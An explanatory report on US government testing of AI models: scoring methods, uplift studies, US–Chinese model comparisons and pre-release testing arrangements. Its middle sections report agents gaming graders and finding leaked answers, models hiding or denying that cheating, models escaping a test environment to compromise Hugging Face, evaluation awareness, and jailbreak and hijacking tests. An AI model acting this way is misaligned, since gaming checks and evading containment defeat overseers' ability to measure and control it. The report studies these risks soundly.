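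The effect of a gain depends on where the model starts:

| Chance of solving a task at first | After gaining 200 points | After gaining 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

A model that already solves 90% of the tasks on a benchmark can become much more capable without its score rising much. All five models in the July results table scored at least 95% on each of CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, so these tests hardly distinguished between them.

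The estimates also have margins of error. In May, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability a margin of 28 points either way, enough to move a 50% chance of success to about 54% or 46%. This margin covers statistical noise but not errors in the formula itself, which is too simple in some respects. The formula makes no allowance for guessing, although a model that guesses at random will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. It also gives each model a single ability score, so a model that is brilliant at mathematics and poor at programming can score the same as one that is fairly good at both, even though the second would be more useful to a software company. CAISI says it chose this version of the formula because it is simple and predicts results well, and CAISI fits a separate scale for hacking.

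### Stating the uncertainty

In February 2026, CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published NIST AI 800-3, which covers the statistics of benchmark results. Evaluators usually report a single accuracy figure, according to NIST's *New Report*, but that figure could mean either benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark, or generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Most buyers care about generalized accuracy, because their staff are unlikely to ask the exact questions in the benchmark.

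Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a model always gets the same 70 right and the same 30 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, and running the test again will not change that. But a different set of 100 questions of the same kind might include more that the model can't answer. Its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy across all questions of that kind, is therefore estimated at 70%, give or take about 9 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level.

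Real models are less consistent. Suppose instead that the model has a 90% chance on each of 60 questions and a 20% chance on each of the other 40, for an average of 62%. The error bars then depend on how many times it attempts each question:

| Attempts at each question | Error bar for benchmark accuracy | Error bar for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±6.7 points | ±9.5 points |
| 10 | ±2.1 points | ±7.1 points |
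| 100 | ±0.7 points | ±6.8 points |

The error bars are calculated from two sources of variation. The first is luck, since the model sometimes gets the same question right and sometimes wrong. In this example, the variance from luck, averaged over the questions, is about 0.118. The second is the difference in difficulty between questions, whose variance is also about 0.118. Benchmark accuracy is affected only by luck, so its standard error is √(0.118 / (100 × attempts)). Generalized accuracy is affected by both, so its standard error is √((0.118 + 0.118 / attempts) / 100). The error bars are 1.96 times these values. Repeating the test reduces the error from luck, but only adding questions reduces the error from differences in difficulty.

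An evaluator who uses the wrong error bar can conclude that one model is better than another without enough evidence. NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also found that a common shortcut, dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives error bars that are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

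An evaluator can estimate generalized accuracy without an elaborate statistical model, but NIST argues that a suitable one gives more precise results. It tested generalized linear mixed models, which are closely related to Item Response Theory, on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method estimates each language model's ability and treats the difficulty of each question as a random draw from a population. It produced narrower error bars than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

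The method also reveals patterns that an average score hides. The tested models scored about 83% on each of two sets of puzzles, one about simple tables and one about formal logic. Their results on any single table question were fairly consistent, but they did much better on some table questions than on others. On the logic puzzles, their results were less consistent on any single question but differed less between questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so it isn't safe to assume that a model that passes the hard questions can be trusted with the easy ones.

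No statistical model can fix a badly chosen population of questions, though. Benchmark developers don't draw their questions at random from all those that scientists or nurses ask. An estimate of generalized accuracy therefore applies only to questions that a similar team would have written and filtered in a similar way. The error bar doesn't cover the difference between those questions and a hospital's actual work, which may well be larger than the statistical error.

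### Uplift studies

Benchmarks measure what a model can do without a person's help. Both the White House's hopes for adoption and the fear that AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon depend on what people can do with a model, which uplift studies measure more directly. The centre's draft guide to uplift studies, NIST SP 2400-801, is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST.

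The usual uplift study is a randomised trial. Researchers give a randomly chosen half of the participants access to an AI system, keep the other half as a control group, and set everyone the same task. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise similar, so a large enough difference in their results is probably due to AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 specialists about 16 uplift studies, 15 of them randomised trials. The studies covered fields from biology to software engineering, and the median study had 110 participants.

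Keeping a control group free of AI has become difficult. AI is now part of search engines and office software, so researchers have to decide what "without AI" means, and the measured uplift depends on their decision. Participants can also cheat more easily than in a drug trial, because anyone with internet access can open a chatbot in another window. Researchers respond by blocking websites, lending out restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty afterwards so they can exclude data from participants who admit to cheating.

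Choosing which result to compare is just as difficult in studies of weapons. Researchers can't let volunteers make a pathogen, so they test a safer task that resembles one step of the process. One of the specialists pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon does not rule out uplift on the others. Researchers also can't recruit terrorists, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and skills differ. Even in harmless subjects, the right people may be too expensive, which is why one study of legal work used law students instead of lawyers.

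Uplift studies also need many participants. Suppose 11 of 55 people succeed without AI and 22 of 55 succeed with it. The success rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about 3 points to 37. A study would need nearly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller rise, from 20% to 30%. If 600 people each worked eight hours at $50 an hour, their pay alone would be $240,000.

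Researchers can simply rerun a benchmark on the next model, but they cannot easily repeat an uplift study, because they need new participants who have not already done the task. The model may also change during a study. One specialist told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an unannounced update. By the time a year-long uplift study ends, few people may still use the model it tested.

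The nonprofit METR has run into several of these problems. Its first study, using data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced software developers 20% slower. It began a larger trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged the new data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably measure the hours of people who ran several agents at once.

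In a later pilot, METR compared people using two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Fable 5, so it didn't need a control group working without AI. Researchers randomly assigned each participant one of the models and gave them up to eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older one achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). This design measures the gain from one model to the next, not how much AI helps in total, and the pilot covered only one task.

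### Agents that cheat

An agent that can use the internet and run programs can complete a task in many ways, some of which defeat the purpose of the test. CAISI built an AI tool to search the logs of its past evaluations for such cases. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers implemented it. They found two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing what the testers wanted.

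| Benchmark | What the agent should have done | What it did instead | Share of logs in which cheating produced a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve a hacking puzzle | Found the published answer | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a fault in software | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a fault in software | Passed the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
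| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Exploit a particular flaw | Got the required result some other way | 4.8% |

These figures are minimums, because people checked every success in the table but the search tool may have missed others. Most of the rates are too low to affect a comparison, since the statistical error on these benchmarks is often several points, but the 4.8% rate on CVE-Bench could. If a model seemed to solve 20% of the tasks and 4.8 points of that came from cheating, its real success rate would be about 15%. Much of the cheating occurred on a few badly designed tasks, where several models found the same loopholes.

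Cheating could also distort comparisons between older and newer models. On Cybench, only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two of the more recent models in the logs, succeeded by finding answers online, and GPT-5 did so more often. If better models are also better at cheating, their scores will exaggerate how much they have improved. However, the older GPT-4o also cheated successfully on CVE-Bench, so this is at most a tendency.

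Failed attempts were far more common. CAISI found that all 14 models it checked had tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle without solving it, and none of the guesses was right. Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes, telling agents clearly what is against the rules, and reading the logs. But people cannot read every log, and NIST warns that spot checks can miss behaviour this rare, so it suggests using AI tools to help search them.

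CAISI's figures come from logs it had collected by late 2025, and newer models still cheat. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for this, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had attempted to cheat in hacking exercises. CyberScoop reported that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. They also often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so testers who rely on that reasoning to catch cheating will miss some of it.

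Agents can also cause harm outside the test. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment in July 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the incident renewed scrutiny of evaluation methods. CAISI has since issued advice on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation.

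### What the tests miss

An average score does not show whether a model is dependable. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time will complete five such tasks in a row only 59% of the time, which could rule it out for a factory even if its benchmark score is high. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) refers the centre to its researchers' work on agent reliability as relevant to this kind of guidance.

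Tests of safeguards are less informative for open-weight models, because someone who downloads the model can alter it so that it no longer refuses. CAISI tried to get past GLM-5.2's safeguards by rewording its requests, and it therefore described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

The hardest problem is what researchers call evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that behaves more cautiously when it detects a test will look safer than it is, and one that holds back its abilities will look less capable than it is. More questions and more attempts do not help, because every error bar described above assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems and published *All Governance Papers*, has urged NIST to develop methods for dealing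 with evaluation awareness in agents. Making tests more realistic should help, but a model that becomes better at other tasks may also become better at noticing the remaining differences between tests and real use. Some of these failures may come to light only after release, if anyone is monitoring the model's behaviour in real use.

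## What have the government's tests shown about American and Chinese models?

Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published six assessments of Chinese models, one of them jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The Chinese models trailed the best American ones by a little on mathematics and science questions and by a lot on hacking and long programming tasks. In overall ability, CAISI's results put them about eight months behind in May 2026 and about six in July. Other researchers have estimated gaps of two to ten months. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers used different tests.

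### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

CAISI started with DeepSeek, comparing three of the company's models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks in September 2025. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The lead was narrow when the models only had to answer questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, V3.1 scored 89% and Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 90%. But on the hacking puzzles of Cybench, V3.1 solved 40% and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. One of the American models also performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average.

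The largest differences were in security. CAISI tried to hijack AI agents in a simulated workplace. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents running on American frontier models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of presenting a request to get round a model's safeguards, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

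In December CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. That description slightly understated the gains. K2 Thinking did no better than V3.1 on Cybench, but it scored 14 percentage points higher on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, and about 7 points higher on each of two mathematics tests. It narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the mathematics tests.

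CAISI also asked K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages. Its answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A buyer who tested the model only in English would miss most of the censorship.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI published its evaluation a week later. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested, with an overall ability close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

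This time the Chinese model did better on cost. CAISI looked for an American model of similar ability and price, and only OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare costs. It ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, counting only tasks that both models solved.

The range is wide because the cost of a task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens a model uses. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new ones and rereads 19.6 million. At the developers' prices, this would cost about $1.68 with V4 Pro and $2.67 with GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro is cheaper here mainly because DeepSeek charges very little for repeated input, but it would lose that advantage if it needed many more tokens to finish the same job.

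### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Six weeks after the V4 Pro evaluation, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI said it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Overall, it performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. At hacking, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 higher, between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but the model scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test. The table shows how much the gap between American and Chinese models varies from test to test. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use.

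| Test (score in %) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws into working attacks) | not tested | 21 | 41 | 57 |
| Hacking puzzles | 32 | 39 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench (private programming test) | 44 | 42 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public programming test) | 74 | 75 | 81 | 90 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
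| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics contest) | 96 | 96 | 96 | 98 |

GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI used published jailbreaks. But it refused none of 10 tasks in which it had to work as an agent and build an attack on a known software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

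GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking far better than DeepSeek's models had the year before. None of the publicly known attacks worked on it. When CAISI's automated system repeatedly generated new ones, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. The weakness CAISI found in 2025 was therefore a fault of particular DeepSeek models, and not every Chinese model shares it.

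Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights within two weeks. In the meantime, British and American testers examined only its hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports an ExploitBench score of 32% for K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own July report gives GLM-5.2 21% on the same benchmark, so differences of a few points mean little. K3 did not achieve full control of the target program, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20.

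The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. But the network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so the result applies to small, badly protected systems.

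The last assessment covered GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find security flaws and held back its weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai gave the model's ExploitBench score as 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) noted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it published its findings on 17 September.

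Fasano and colleagues also ran their own tests. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so that comparison needs some caution. The security company Irregular, which doesn't sell a rival model, also found GLM-5.3 unusually strong. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

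### Turning a gap into months

To measure capability lag, meaning the time between a leading model reaching a level of ability and a rival matching it, CAISI plots each model's ability, estimated with Item Response Theory, against its release date. It then keeps only the record-setters, the models that beat every earlier one from the same country. In July it started with OpenAI's o1 and fitted a straight line to each country's record-setters by least squares, the standard way of drawing a line as close as possible to a set of points. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines. If they are parallel, it is easy to calculate:

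lag in months = gap in points / points gained per month

CAISI's May figures give a rough example. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months before GPT-5.5. American models had therefore gained about 460 points in that time, or 54 a month. Dividing the 460-point gap by that rate gives the lag of eight and a half months.

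At that pace, the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score corresponds to only about two weeks. The choice of benchmarks can easily matter more. If a different set of tests had raised V4 Pro's score by 100 points and left the American scores alone, its lag would have been nearly two months shorter.

American models did not improve at a steady pace, though. Opus 4.6 scored 999 points in May's evaluation, so American models took six months to gain the first 200 points after GPT-5 and only eleven weeks to gain the next 260. The eight-month lag means only that DeepSeek reached in April 2026 a level that OpenAI had reached the previous August. A Chinese model could take much longer than eight months to match GPT-5.5 if the recent American gains are hard to copy, or less time if they are easy.

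### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking are fairly close together. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, as CAISI had also found, and the older Opus 4.5 on the networks. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The group Lyptus Research put open models 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 scored about the same as closed models had six to seven months earlier, on an index built by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks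 AI progress.

The gap in overall ability is more disputed. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January; its earlier estimate was three months. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each open model with the first closed model to get the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2, the best open model it lists, 3.4 months behind.

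The disagreement is clearest when several testers have examined the same model:

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall ability | about 8 months (level with GPT-5) | about 6 months (level with GPT-5.2) |
| Artificial Analysis scores, overall ability | 2.2 months (level with Sonnet 4.6) | 3.4 months (level with GPT-5.4) |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months (level with Opus 4.5) | 4 months (level with Opus 4.6) |

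Private questions explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lag by eight to ten months on private benchmarks but only four to six on public ones. CAISI's results fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 was 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public programming test and 36 behind on PortBench. Chinese developers may have trained their models on public questions or very similar ones, deliberately or not.

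But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because CAISI's hacking puzzles are public and V4 Pro still solved less than half as many of them as GPT-5.5. The kind of task matters too. Open models do well on exam questions and short programming jobs, but worse when they have to work through a long problem as an agent, so the lag will look shorter on an index with many exam questions.

Weighting has a similar effect. In May CAISI gave each of its five subject areas equal weight. Hacking and abstract reasoning had only one current test each, so those two tests counted for far more than any of the three mathematics tests, on which V4 Pro was nearly level. V4 Pro also got two of its worst results on those two tests, scoring 46% on the abstract reasoning puzzles while GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI's July results for GLM-5.2 do not include those puzzles, so some of the apparent narrowing of the gap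 from eight months to six may come from the change in tests. RedMonk (2026), a firm of software industry analysts, warned that its own comparison of open and closed models might give different results with a different selection of benchmarks.

Even within hacking, the choice of task can reverse the ranking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that when GLM-5.2 came out, it performed on par with leading American models in tests by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep on investigating security incidents and finding flaws. CAISI tested whether models could exploit flaws and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the best American ones. GLM-5.3 showed the same pattern in Z.ai's own tests, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailing both at turning flaws into attacks.

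The estimates also compare different groups of models. CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, while Epoch AI and UK AISI compare open-weight models with closed ones. The results overlap because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. But OpenAI has also released open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

Restricted and unreleased models also complicate the comparison. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, and 36 behind Mythos Preview. Including Mythos Preview makes the American lead look much bigger in points but doesn't change which older model GLM-5.2 matches. The estimates all rely on release dates, so if an American company uses a model internally for months before releasing it, the true lag is longer than the chart shows.

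Some of the disagreement may be noise. Epoch AI scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 on its index, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 scored 150.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, so the interval covers all the progress OpenAI made between August 2025 and April 2026. Part of that uncertainty probably shifts every model's score in the same direction, which would matter less for comparisons. Still, the difference between a three-month lag and a four-month lag is too small to mean much.

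### Ability per dollar

All these estimates of lag ignore price, where the open models look much stronger. UK AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. A task cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which roughly matches it on the short tasks. In another pair, a task cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2.

CAISI found a much smaller advantage for V4 Pro because it compared the model with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model. That comparison is useful to a company that wants the lowest bill, while a company that already pays for Opus and wonders what it would save by switching will learn more from UK AISI's figures.

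Interconnects, a newsletter that covers open models, describes a market split along these lines. Many customers pay for the most capable closed model because it can do valuable things that no other model can. Once an open model can do a task, using it saves a great deal of money. On this view, a six-month lag matters a great deal to someone looking for new security flaws but hardly at all to someone sorting invoices.

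### Can CAISI judge fairly?

CAISI has a conflict of interest because the government has told it both to promote American AI and to assess foreign rivals. Its political superiors openly favor American AI. When the first DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", although CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company.

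CAISI's best defence is that it publishes its methods. Anyone can rerun the public benchmarks, and for V4 Pro CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance. It has also published results that favour Chinese companies, including V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. UK AISI used its own hacking tasks and matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model as CAISI did. UK AISI is a partner of CAISI, so it is not a fully independent check, but it has no duty to promote American products.

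Committing to benchmarks in advance has limits, however, because by May 2026 CAISI already knew from earlier work that DeepSeek was weakest at hacking and software engineering. It had good reason to test both, because assessing AI's hacking ability is central to its job and programming is one of the main commercial uses of AI. Sceptics still have to take it on trust that PortBench, which produced some of the widest gaps, is sound.

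The comparison of safeguards is also less even than it looks. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on and the Chinese models without added filters. Users would normally get the models in those conditions if they ran the Chinese ones on their own servers. But a company that added its own filter to GLM-5.2 might get better results, and so might a customer of Z.ai's online service, which CAISI did not test.

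On balance, the scores look trustworthy and the official commentary less so, though CAISI's language has become more careful since 2025. Its first DeepSeek announcement had "Shortcomings and Risks" in the title, while its summary of GLM-5.2 called the results on safeguards and security "mixed".

### What the results are good for

The reports are most useful to buyers with a specific job in mind. A bank that wants an agent to read customers' emails should care a great deal about hijacking, and CAISI's tests give it a reason to avoid DeepSeek's 2025 models. A publisher working in Chinese should pay attention to the censorship results. The refusal results are harder to interpret, because a model that refuses less can help defenders as well as attackers. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models after American models declined to help.

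Buyers also need recent results, and these reports go out of date quickly. Between June and August 2026, the best open-weight model at hacking changed from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 and then to GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3, which CAISI assessed in September, is still the latest Chinese model on NIST's list of CAISI publications.

The hacking results are probably the most valuable as warnings. Several groups using different tests agree that open-weight models reach a given level of hacking ability roughly four to seven months after the best closed models. UK AISI treats this gap as the time defenders have to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. A hospital or power company can act on that estimate even if it is wrong by a month or two.

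The reports offer weaker support for export policy. Officials would expect a steady lag if restrictions on advanced chips were slowing Chinese developers, but also if American companies simply had more money or an earlier start, and a benchmark cannot separate these causes. Copying would make the lag even harder to interpret. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that Z.ai might have built GLM-5.2 partly by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of other models, in this case GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. If Graphistry is right, GLM-5.2's scores are weak evidence of what Z.ai could do alone with the chips it has.

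None of the reports can show who is winning overall. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, and CAISI's few commercial figures are mixed. Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, but it had doubled every year since 2022, and investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% in the first nine months of 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out, but a month later it had less than 5% of the downloads that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss had one month after its own release.

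## What happens when a company gives the government a model before release?

The government can test an open-weight model without permission, but it needs the developer's consent to examine an unreleased closed one. American companies can give that consent in two ways. Since 2024, some have signed agreements with the testing centre at NIST. Since the summer of 2026, companies have also been able to use a framework that the White House created under Executive Order 14409 for models with unusual hacking ability.

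| | Agreements with the testing centre | Framework under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2024 | Summer 2026 |
| Subject of the tests | Hacking, biology, chemistry, safeguards and general ability | Hacking ability |
| Main decision-maker | The testing centre | The director of the NSA |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Undisclosed |
| Others with early access | Specialists from other agencies | Trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure |

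### Agreements with five developers

The centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The companies agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after public release. In return, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

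In May 2026, CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, but NIST did not list the changes. The government had become more interested in testing partly because of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to UPI's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026). Anthropic had restricted the model a month earlier because it was so good at finding security flaws.

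Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with some or all of its safeguards removed, so that refusals do not hide its abilities. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems. Testers can't send a question based on secret intelligence about a foreign weapons program to a company's ordinary servers, because the company's staff might read it in the logs.

Specialists from elsewhere in the government join through TRAINS, a task force that CAISI chairs. The institute set it up in November 2024 with the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments, and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories took part. Its members can help with the tests as well as comment on them. In a biology test, for example, a government scientist could judge whether a model's instructions would work, which CAISI's automated graders did not check when they scored GLM-5.2. The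 task force also means that a developer doesn't have to negotiate with each agency separately.

After the tests, CAISI sends its findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. NIST calls any resulting changes "voluntary product improvements". Officials also learn what American models can do, sometimes before the public knows a model exists.

The public learns much less about the tests. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. But NIST's list of the centre's work includes no report on an American model since the one on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

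In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Trump's new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, so the pause either was short or did not apply to Chinese models.

Some of this secrecy is justified. Publishing a flaw before the developer has fixed it would help attackers, and an unreleased model's abilities are a commercial secret. Both reasons become much weaker once the developer has fixed the flaw and released the model.

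### Tests with a known outcome

In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested two models before release and published the results. UK AISI's list of publications shows that they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, then OpenAI's o1. On 40 public hacking puzzles, o1 solved 45% and the best of the other models they tried solved 35%, a difference of only four puzzles. The institutes had limited time, and they published the o1 report nearly two weeks after OpenAI released the model, so the report could not have helped anyone outside OpenAI prepare for the launch.

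The best-documented fix came in 2025, after CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. According to OpenAI's account that September, CAISI's staff used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version. They found two security flaws that OpenAI's engineers had at first thought nobody could exploit. By combining the flaws with a hijacking attack, the testers could take control of the agent's computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

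Supporters of government testing hope for cases like this one, in which the testers found a serious flaw that the developer had underestimated, and the developer then fixed it. But the testers found the flaw after the product was already on sale. Early access gave them a head start, and the agreement's provision for testing after release was just as important.

Anthropic reported a similar experience the same month. American and British testers had attacked early versions of the filters that protect its models, and found a way past them that worked for many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic said it redesigned part of the system in response, instead of just blocking that attack.

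Both accounts come from the companies, which have more reason to publicise a problem they fixed than one they left alone. The accounts show that the testing can lead to fixes, but not how often it does.

### The procedure in Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after the White House withdrew an earlier draft in May. In section 3, he gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to build a new system for models with advanced hacking ability. NIST was only one of the bodies they had to consult. The law firm Ropes & Gray called it significant that an intelligence agency would take the lead in evaluating commercial AI.

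The text in the Federal Register describes a procedure with five steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on passes the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A model that passes is a covered frontier model.
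3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early.
5. The developer releases the model to the public when it chooses. Nothing in section 3 authorises the government to require a licence or approval.

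Because the benchmark is secret, a company may not know in advance whether its model will pass the threshold. Ropes & Gray noted that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria, although it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard. The agencies can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might still learn how its own model did.

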